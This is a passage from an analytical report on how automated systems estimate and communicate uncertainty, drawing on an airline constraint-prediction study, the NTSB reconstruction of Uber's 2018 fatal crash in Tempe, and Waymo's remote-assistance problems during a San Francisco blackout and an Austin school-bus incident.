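| 95% range for the underlying rate | 47% to 53% | 15% to 85% |
| Chance after three more flights without the constraint | 49.9% | 33% |
| Value per flight of knowing the rate exactly | Almost nothing | €1.87 |

For tomorrow's flight alone, the airline should plan for the constraint in both cases, since 50% is above the 40% threshold. The cases differ in what else the airline can usefully do. Under the long-standing agreement, studying more past flights will not change the decision, but the airline can carry the extra fuel or wait for news about that flight, such as a forecast of storms near the boundary.

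Under the new agreement, three flights without the constraint would bring the probability below the threshold and reverse the decision, so the planner should review it after a few days. The planner could also call the control centre, where someone may know that the constraint applies only during military exercises. Knowing the underlying rate would save an average of €1.87 per flight, because the airline could stop planning for the constraint if the rate were below 40%. Over 300 flights, the saving would be about €560, far more than the cost of a phone call.

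The airline's fuel budget is also less certain under the new agreement. The constraint would probably affect between 130 and 170 of 300 flights under the long-standing agreement, but between about 45 and 255 under the new one.

### What the ensemble can detect

De Falco and Karaarslan split each prediction's entropy into inherent and epistemic parts, as described earlier. If each model simply counted the flights in its own resample, all 50 rates for the long-standing agreement would be close to 50%, and the epistemic part would be less than 0.001 bits. For the new agreement, resamples of the four flights would give rates from 0% to 100%, and the epistemic part would be about 0.22 bits. The total would be 1 bit in both cases.

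Resampling would fail if controllers had applied the new constraint to all four flights. Every resample would then contain only flights with the constraint, so all 50 models would predict 100% and the epistemic estimate would be zero. But four flights are weak evidence. Under the assumption used in the table, the chance for the next flight would be 83%, and the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 48%. CatBoost moderates extreme rates, and the researchers added random noise to the training, so the real models would probably give less certain predictions. Those predictions might still be similar across models, because each tree has at most 128 groups for all the constraints in Europe. Flights under a new agreement will therefore often share a group with flights under older ones and receive similar predictions from every model.

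In the published tests, the epistemic estimates were close to zero for correct predictions and rose little for incorrect ones. De Falco and Karaarslan expected low values because the test flights came from the same data as the training flights. They suggest generating unfamiliar examples in future work. Another test could leave all flights under some agreements out of the training data and check whether the estimate rises for those flights.

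In the same study, total uncertainty was highest when the predicted probability was near 50%. This follows from the formula, since the total entropy of a yes-or-no forecast depends only on its average probability. It is 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 90%. A planner who already has the probability therefore learns nothing from the total. The inherent estimate was almost equal to the total, so it adds little, and only the epistemic estimate could give the planner new information.

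The researchers suggest replacing it with the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 50 probabilities, because the two appeared to rise together in a straight line. The gap would be easier to explain, as a planner can understand "between 40% and 60%" without knowing what entropy is. But the two measures are not interchangeable. When the models disagree only slightly, the epistemic part in natural units is approximately

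variance of the probabilities / (2p(1 − p))

where p is their average. Doubling the spread therefore quadruples the epistemic estimate. The same spread also produces an estimate about five times as high around 95% as around 50%. The relationship may look straight over a narrow range of values, but a threshold set on one measure would not always select the same flights as a threshold on the other.

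### From a web page to an operational trial

The researchers built a web tool that shows the agreed and flown trajectories together, with the probability of each constraint. They proposed using colour to show epistemic uncertainty and help users notice unusual inputs, but left the design and use of the colour display to discussions with operational experts.

Planners could easily misread a colour that shows epistemic uncertainty. If green meant low epistemic uncertainty, nearly every prediction in the published test would be green, including most of the 18% that were wrong. A green 50% would mean that the training data included many similar flights and that the two outcomes were about equally likely, but a planner might read it as a reliable prediction. The wording "500 of 1,000 similar flights" or "2 of 4 similar flights" would show both the probability and the amount of evidence behind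 it. An ensemble of decision trees does not produce such counts directly, so the designers would have to define what makes flights similar.

The experts were to decide what probability would justify planning for a constraint, whether the uncertainty was useful, and whether the predictions would reduce the workload of controllers and pilots. CORDIS's *Network Trajectory Based Operations*, a summary of the project up to the end of 2024, reports that the partners had agreed on a validation plan and started developing prototypes. It says the part of the project that included the predictor was expected to reach technology readiness level 6, at which a prototype works in a realistic setting. It gives no results for the predictor.

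A follow-up project takes a different approach to the same problem. According to SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking's *Grant Agreement* (2026), it will convert letters of agreement from static documents into a computer-readable format and store them in a central repository. Control centres could also relax or deactivate a constraint during the day and inform everyone affected. Trials of both ideas are due in mid-2028.

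If this works, an airline could look up some of what it now has to predict. Predictions made hours ahead would still be necessary, but they might become less reliable, because centres that can renegotiate a constraint every day may not apply it as often as they did in 2023. The predictor could also distort its own future training data. An airline that expects a constraint and plans an early descent may fly that descent even when the controller would have waived the constraint. The records would then show the constraint as applied, and the next model would overestimate how often controllers apply it.

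### Should a vehicle communicate its confidence?

Unlike an airline planner, a pedestrian in front of an automated car has no time to read an uncertainty estimate and cannot phone someone to ask about it. Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Navigating uncertainty* that automated vehicles should communicate how confident they are. The article brings together research from neuroscience, robotics and psychology but reports no new experiment.

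Cooke and colleagues consider a pedestrian who is unsure whether an approaching car will stop. The pedestrian hesitates, which makes it harder for the car to predict whether they will cross. If the car slows down because it is uncertain, the pedestrian has to interpret that as well. A clear signal from the car could break this cycle by making the pedestrian's behaviour easier to predict. Cooke and colleagues conclude that a car should estimate its own uncertainty accurately, drive more cautiously when epistemic uncertainty is high, and communicate its confidence to the people nearby. They describe this as a hypothesis.

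In one experiment, Faas and colleagues tested external displays that told pedestrians an automated car intended to give way. The pedestrians started crossing sooner, felt safer and rated the encounter more positively. The displays conveyed the car's intention but not how likely the car was to carry it out. Starting to cross sooner is a benefit only if the car does stop. If the car had failed to detect the pedestrian and was giving way for some other reason, the same display could lead the pedestrian into danger.

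People can still feel uncertain when a vehicle's intentions are clear. In research on delivery drones by Lingam and colleagues, people who knew where a drone would drop its parcel sometimes walked towards the spot while still unsure whether it was safe. People also found straight approaches less predictable than curved ones, and trusted the drone less when it approached in a straight line. In a study of automated vehicles by Franssen and colleagues, passengers reported more uncertainty when the windows were opaque or the steering wheel was missing. A perfectly calibrated prediction model would not change how people react to an opaque window. Cooke and colleagues note that people's sense of uncertainty is often independent of the uncertainty the system is managing.

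A stated confidence level may also not change what a pedestrian does. Crossing now instead of waiting might save five seconds, but a collision could be fatal, so a sensible pedestrian would wait whether the car displayed an 80% or a 99% chance of stopping. Forecasts can change the airline's decision because real ones fall on both sides of its 40% threshold. It would help the pedestrian more if the car braked early and visibly when it was uncertain.

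### Showing the two kinds separately

Uncertainty estimates are more useful to people who can overrule a system, such as planners, controllers and some drivers. Whether the estimates improve their decisions depends on how well they would decide without the system. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions and gets 90 right. Its total uncertainty is high for 30 of the 100, which fall into two groups.

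| Predictions | Number | System right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | 70 | 70 | Not asked |
| High inherent uncertainty | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| High epistemic uncertainty | 10 | 5 | 8 |

If a display marks all 30 uncertain predictions and the person overrules the system on each, 92 of the 100 decisions will be right. If it marks only the ten with high epistemic uncertainty, 93 will be right, and the person will judge a third as many cases. The person does slightly worse than the system in the other 20 because neither has the information that would settle them.

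If the uncertainty estimates are poor, displaying them can make decisions worse even when users understand the display and respond as its designers intended. If a system is right on 90 of 100 predictions and the display marks 30 of the 100 at random for a person to decide, the system would have been right on about 27 of those 30. A person who is right on only 24 reduces the number of correct decisions from 90 to about 87, and spends time on all 30.

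This gives a theoretical reason to show epistemic uncertainty separately, but it assumes that the system can identify the right ten cases and that people will treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. De Falco and Karaarslan did not test their proposed colours on planners, and none of the experiments that Cooke and colleagues describe showed people the two kinds separately. A suitable experiment would show one group only the probability, a second group the probability with a single uncertainty value, and a third group the probability with a separate value for each kind. Researchers would need to count both how often people followed the system when it was wrong and how often they overruled it when it was right, since a display could improve one and worsen the other. They would also need to measure workload and response time. Five extra seconds of reading matter little when planning tomorrow's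 flight, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time.

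## The fatal Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, 2018

A person can overrule an automated system only while watching it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself, and its operator had been looking down towards a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

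The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at the speed limit of about 72 km/h in the right-hand of two lanes. The pedestrian was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. It was dark, but street lights lit the road. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

### The last 5.6 seconds

After the first radar detection, the labels came from lidar, a laser scanner. "Unknown" stands for the category that the system called "other".

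| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between left lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
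| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. It had slowed somewhat, but mainly for a right turn at the next junction.

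### How a new label erased the past

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and from a goal that depended on its label. Vehicles and bicycles usually had the goal of travelling along their lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The system could still predict a crossing from the person's movement if the label stayed the same, but it never labelled the person in this crash as a pedestrian.

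Each time the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. One position is not enough to calculate a velocity, so the system usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the system used the assigned goal to predict a path along the left lane, but the pedestrian was walking across that lane the whole time.

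The NTSB's measurements suggest that the lost history would have helped predict the pedestrian's path. She was about 3 metres from the central kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, when the car was still 74 metres away, she had just entered the left lane, about 6 metres from the kerb. She was therefore walking at roughly 1.8 metres a second. At that speed, she would be about 13 metres from the kerb after another 3.9 seconds, well inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres.

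### One second without braking

The system classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or required the deceleration to change faster than 5 m/s³. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it made the system delay braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

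If the danger remained after one second, the system braked up to its limits only when this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. To stop in that distance, it needed an average deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². That exceeded the system's limit, although police tests found that the vehicle could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road.

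Removing the suppression alone would have achieved little. If the system had braked immediately within its own limits, the impact speed would still have been about 56 km/h, because braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². With the 20 m/s³ limit on the build-up that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. These rough calculations ignore any delay in the brakes.

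### The operator and the company

The software and the operator both failed to prevent the crash, and the NTSB named the operator's failure, not the software's, as the probable cause. The operator was not monitoring the road and the automated system because they were distracted by a personal phone, which was streaming a television show. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

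The NTSB listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. The board also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations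 of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

### Uncertainty that never reached the planner

The NTSB's timeline provides material for analysing the crash in terms of inherent and epistemic uncertainty, although the NTSB did not do so itself. The system kept changing its label for the same pedestrian, which was a sign of epistemic uncertainty about what it was tracking. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's movements, could use only one label at a time. It received "vehicle", then "unknown", then "vehicle" again, and treated each as certain.

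Most of this uncertainty seems to have been epistemic. Uber later replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software and reported that this version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact. The original data must therefore have contained enough information to identify her, although Uber ran the test itself and its engineers already knew about the crash. The uncertainty about her next movement was partly inherent, because even a perfect classifier could not have known whether she would stop at the edge of the car's lane.

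The missing crossing goal was a design flaw that more driving had not fixed. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, but the part of the software that assigned goals did not account for such crossings.

### Keeping three possibilities

Suppose the planner had instead received a probability for each label. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before the impact. If it had slowed at 3 m/s² for the first second, it could still have stopped in time by then braking at about 5 m/s². If it had waited a second before slowing, it would have had about 28 metres left, too little to stop within the system's limits.

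This example treats a collision as 1,000 times as bad as slowing early. Each possible object has its own path and its own chance of entering the car's lane when the car would hit it.

| Possible object | Probability | Predicted path | Chance of a collision if the car waits | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 50% | Along the left lane | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| Vehicle | 30% | Along the left lane | 0.05% | 0.15 |
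| Unknown | 20% | Continues sideways, but may stop | 10% | 20 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.04% | 20.4 |

A planner that kept all three possible labels would slow down, because slowing has a loss of 1 and waiting has an expected loss of 20.4, almost all of it from the least likely label. If the planner received only the most likely label, "bicycle", it would calculate a loss of 0.5 for waiting and keep its speed. Slowing would also give the classifier more time to identify the object, which helps when the uncertainty is epistemic.

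The costs and probabilities are invented, and the example assumes that slowing prevents every collision while waiting prevents none. It also assumes that the planner keeps a record of how the unknown object has moved. If the planner treated that object as stationary and outside the car's path, as Uber's system did, the expected cost of waiting would be only 0.4 and the car would keep its speed, so probabilities alone would not have been enough. A system that kept the tracking history might have predicted the crossing even if it gave the object only a single label.

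The probabilities must also be calibrated. If the classifier overconfidently assigned 99.9% probability to "bicycle" and 0.1% to "unknown", waiting would have an expected cost of 0.6, and the planner would again make the wrong choice.

### Passing uncertainty through every stage

The year before the crash, McAllister, Gal and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) against passing single labels between parts of the driving software. They divided the software into perception, prediction and decision. Even if each part makes few errors on its own, an error in one can cause errors in the next. They therefore wanted every part to take probabilities as inputs and produce them as outputs, so that the software commits to a single choice only in its final command to the vehicle.

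In a hypothetical example from McAllister and colleagues, an automated car approaches a junction and its perception software misses the indicator of an oncoming car. If the perception software passes on only firm labels, the prediction software assumes that the oncoming car will go straight on. If it passes on probabilities, the prediction software can allow for the chance that the car is about to turn, and the automated car can slow down. McAllister and colleagues acknowledged that representing and passing on the uncertainty fast enough for driving was an unsolved problem.

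Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) later tested parts of the idea in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*. They noted that most prediction methods used only the most likely values for an object's position and movement, and were often overconfident as a result. They developed a way to pass the uncertainty in those values on to the prediction.

*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) addresses uncertainty about labels. It describes HAICU, a trajectory-forecasting network that receives the probability of every class. On recordings from Tokyo, HAICU's average error over three seconds was 0.65 metres, slightly lower than the 0.69 metres when the same design received only the top label. On recordings from the company Lyft, the errors were almost the same, at 0.43 and 0.44 metres, because Lyft's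 classifier nearly always gave one class a probability close to 100%, so the other probabilities added little information.

Labels were also unstable in the Lyft data, where the most likely class changed during observation for 2.1% of all road users. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of these cases, because the wrong labels usually lasted longer than that.

### The cost of needless braking

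A car that slowed whenever a label changed would have slowed for about one road user in fifty in the Lyft data, and most of these cases were probably harmless. With the costs in the example, slowing is the better choice whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 0.1%. At that threshold, the car would slow needlessly 999 times for every collision it prevented. McAllister and colleagues accept that a car cannot be designed only to avoid collisions, because it would then never move.

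Needless braking can also cause crashes. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking, but Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms. However, its remedy applied when only hard braking could help. A false alarm does much less harm if the car responds several seconds earlier by slowing gently. In the example, slowing remains the better choice until its cost exceeds 20.4.

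In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of too much caution in simulated traffic. Their planner keeps the car out of the region where another vehicle may be, and they enlarged or shrank that region by scaling HAICU's predicted variances.

| Variances multiplied by | Overall driving score | Progress compared with an expert driver | Average time to collision (seconds) |
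|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 70% | 2.3 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 68% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 60% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 58% | 2.0 |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if it kept its speed, so a higher figure is safer. Shrinking the region let the car make more progress but lowered its time to collision. Shah and colleagues call this a trade-off between progress and safety, but enlarging the region did not make the car safer. The times have standard errors of about 0.7 seconds, so the differences may be due to chance.

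The same study reports that HAICU scored 0.79 with predictions eight seconds ahead, while a similar network that ignores class probabilities scored 0.55. This is weak evidence for passing on class uncertainty, because the driving benchmark, nuPlan, contains no class probabilities for HAICU to use. A predictor that assumes every road user keeps a constant velocity scored 0.72.

### What Uber changed

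Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. According to the NTSB, the system now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. When Uber replayed the crash data, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The NTSB's description of the changes does not mention passing class probabilities to the planner.

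After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving. It also put a second person back in each vehicle, installed a camera system that responded when the operator looked away for several seconds, and created a separate safety department. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this does not show how often the new system would brake needlessly at 72 km/h.

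### What road-vehicle standards ask

Three standards now cover weaknesses of this kind. One of them, ISO 21448, covers hazards that come from a design's limits when no part has failed. The Tempe crash fits that description because the automated system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It addresses risks from "output insufficiencies", which could include an unstable label. Its public scope describes properties a manufacturer can use to argue that an AI system is free of unreasonable risk, but leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The scope does not mention calibration or how uncertainty passes between components. In February 2026, ISO marked the document for revision.

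UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use. The 2022 edition revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking. UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the vehicle as it drives, so a developer could not rely on an attentive operator as Uber did. Its public scope sets no test for uncertainty estimates. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* states that developers need not publish their safety cases, and that an assessment report describes how far a case meets the standard without revealing the case's contents. A developer could therefore conform to UL 4600 without telling the public how its vehicles respond to an object whose label keeps changing.

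## Waymo vehicles that ask people for help

Unlike Uber's test vehicle, Waymo's robotaxis have no operator on board. When a vehicle's software is uncertain, it can send a question to a person elsewhere. Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, calls this remote assistance. The person answers the question but does not drive the vehicle, and the software determines how to use the answer.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use staff to help their driverless vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks can only give information or advice, and that a truck that gets no reply should pull safely off the road. Waymo's letter to the senator describes a similar arrangement. A vehicle asks for help when a situation is ambiguous and more context might be useful, even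 if it could proceed confidently. It keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits, and it resolves most of its questions before anyone answers. Answers take "a matter of seconds" on average. The staff, whom Waymo calls agents, do not watch particular vehicles. Each takes the next question of a type they are certified to handle, then returns to a common pool.

As of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, according to both the letter and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet then had about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 for each agent on duty, though not all the vehicles were on the road at once.

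The public record does not show how Waymo's vehicles compute uncertainty, whether they separate inherent from epistemic uncertainty, or what threshold triggers a question. Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles.

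### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that the agents fell behind, and some vehicles waited in already congested streets.

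*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the two counts are not equivalent because one vehicle may have stopped several times. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

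KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline, so the overload that stopped the vehicles made it harder to get them moved. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

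Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested several possible causes: the outage might have cut the wireless connection, the vehicles might have rejected every suggestion from the agents, or the company might have lacked a good system for sorting requests that exceeded its capacity. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last of these, but outsiders cannot check it in detail. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo cited trade secrets when it declined to give California's regulators the number of stalled vehicles and a timeline. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not disclose how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic.

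### How a shared cause creates a queue

The number of questions that agents can answer depends on how many agents there are and how long each answer takes:

capacity = number of agents / time per answer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 agents serve a city and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, 600 vehicles each ask once every half hour, or 20 questions a minute in total, for unrelated reasons such as a double-parked van or a closed lane. If the questions are independent, more than 40 will arrive in the same minute only about once a month, so 20 agents seem more than enough.

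If the power fails and 300 of the vehicles request help with a dark traffic signal at the same moment, the agents answer them in 15 rounds of 20.

| | Scattered questions | 300 questions at once |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 40 a minute | 40 a minute |
| Average time until the answer | About 30 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Longest time until the answer | Rarely much over 30 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| Vehicles that wait at least two minutes | Almost none | 240 |

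The queue would persist after the first 300 answers because the vehicles would soon reach other dark signals. If each vehicle drove for five minutes between signals and asked for help at every one, it would spend an average of 2.5 minutes at each signal, and about 100 of the 300 vehicles would be stopped at any moment. If each asked at only every other signal, the agents could keep up and the queue would almost disappear.

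Random variation in the number of independent questions partly averages out over a large fleet, but a blackout affects every vehicle in the area at once, like the shared error about hidden junctions in the earlier example. A planner therefore can't learn much from the average rate about how many questions to expect on a bad day.

### A threshold that suits one vehicle

A rule for when to ask for help can make sense for each vehicle and still overload the agents. Suppose an answer at a dark traffic signal reduces the chance of a serious mistake from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and that such a mistake is as bad as 100,000 seconds of delay. The answer is then worth 0.0008 × 100,000, or 80 seconds of delay. On an ordinary day, asking delays the vehicle by only 30 seconds, so it should ask.

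In the blackout, the first vehicle in the queue gets its answer in 30 seconds, so under the rule it should still ask. But its question delays every vehicle behind it. Adding one question to a queue of 299 adds 450 seconds to the fleet's total delay, wherever in the queue it goes, while the answer is worth only 80 seconds. The total excludes delays to ambulances, buses and other drivers stuck behind the vehicles.

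The total delay from one more question about equals the time the agents need to clear the queue, so a better threshold would rise as the queue grows. With 80 seconds at stake, a vehicle should ask only if fewer than about 50 others are waiting. It should ask about more dangerous situations, such as a cable on the road that may be live, even when the queue is long.

The wait for an answer also depends on fleet size. If only 30 vehicles had sent requests at once, the last answer would have arrived within a minute. This is consistent with Waymo's explanation that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it was adapting them to its current scale.

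### The school bus in Austin

An agent who answers promptly can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up pupils on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

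An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

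The vehicle was right to stop and ask someone who should have been able to tell whether the signals were active. Its uncertainty was epistemic because the signals were visibly on. Asking a person should help most in cases like this, yet the vehicle would have done better to stay where it was.

The NTSB has not published what the agent saw or why they answered "No". Markey's office asks whether a slow connection might have given the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and the stop arms were out throughout the exchange. Markey's office also argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. Waymo says in its letter that its vehicles refuse unsafe path suggestions. If an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist,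 the vehicle can compare the path with what its sensors detect. A "No" about the signals is harder to check this way, because the vehicle asked when it was uncertain what its sensors were detecting.

### Treating an answer as evidence

A vehicle could instead treat the answer as evidence and combine it with its own estimate. Suppose its software gives an 80% chance that the signals are active, and that agents answer 2% of such questions wrongly, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

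0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 7.5%

If driving past an active bus is 300 times as bad as waiting a little longer, driving on has an expected loss of about 23, compared with 1 for waiting, so the vehicle should keep waiting or ask someone else. A vehicle that treats the answer as certain assigns zero probability to the bus being active and drives on.

A second opinion helps only if the two agents make their mistakes independently. In the last row of the table, half the mistakes come from images that would mislead any agent.

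| Answers received | Chance that the signals are active | Expected loss of driving on |
|---|---|---|
| One "No" | 7.5% | 23 |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 0.17% | 0.5 |
| Two, with half the mistakes shared | 4.0% | 12 |

Two matching answers are enough for the vehicle to go if the people answering make mistakes independently, but it should still wait if they tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement among models in an ensemble is similarly weak evidence when they all trained on the same data. A different view, such as a later image from another camera, would be better evidence.

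The error rate also has to reflect the images that vehicles ask about, which tend to be hard to interpret and may be hard for people as well. Waymo measures how often its agents are correct, but an overall accuracy of 98% could hide a higher error rate on these images. If agents were wrong on 10% of them, the chance that the signals were active after one "No" would be 31%.

### The recall and the investigations

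Before the Austin case, Waymo had already corrected a different software fault involving school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, traces that fault to a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's vehicles also had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a vehicle that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and the vehicle drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

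According to NHTSA, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front, near pupils who were getting off, and along its left side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the affected vehicles so that staying stopped for an active school bus took priority over clearing the way. On 10 December, it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

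The correction made the vehicle's behaviour depend less on a prediction about the bus, which is sensible when a needless wait does so little harm. However, the new priority applies only if the signals are active. On 12 January the vehicle asked a person whether the signals were active, and even after the correction, a wrong answer could make it move.

Waymo said in December that the update had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But the violations continued, and the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

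On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. The total number is confidential. The query replaced the 2025 investigation and could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the update failed. The public record does not show how many of the later incidents involved a wrong answer from an agent.

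Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That period includes the summer holidays, and a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations because a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

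The NTSB was still investigating the school-bus incidents in November 2026 and had not announced a probable cause. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out in 2027 or early 2028.

### What the remedies would cost

Waymo's main response to the blackout was to give its vehicles more context. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the city's supervisors that the company can now notify the fleet of a regional outage, so vehicles at dark signals don't need to request help. One message can replace hundreds of answers when hundreds of vehicles have the same source of uncertainty. Neither the message nor an agent's answer can establish whether the driver on a vehicle's left will wait their turn.

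Vehicles that rely on the message instead of asking an agent lose a human check. In the invented example, agents' answers prevented 0.0008 serious mistakes per crossing, or between five and six over 7,000 crossings. Losing the check would not increase mistakes if the message made the vehicle's own decision as reliable as an agent's confirmation, but Waymo has not published figures that show this. A mistaken message would also reach every vehicle at once. If the power had returned to some streets, vehicles there would need to follow a working signal rather than the message.

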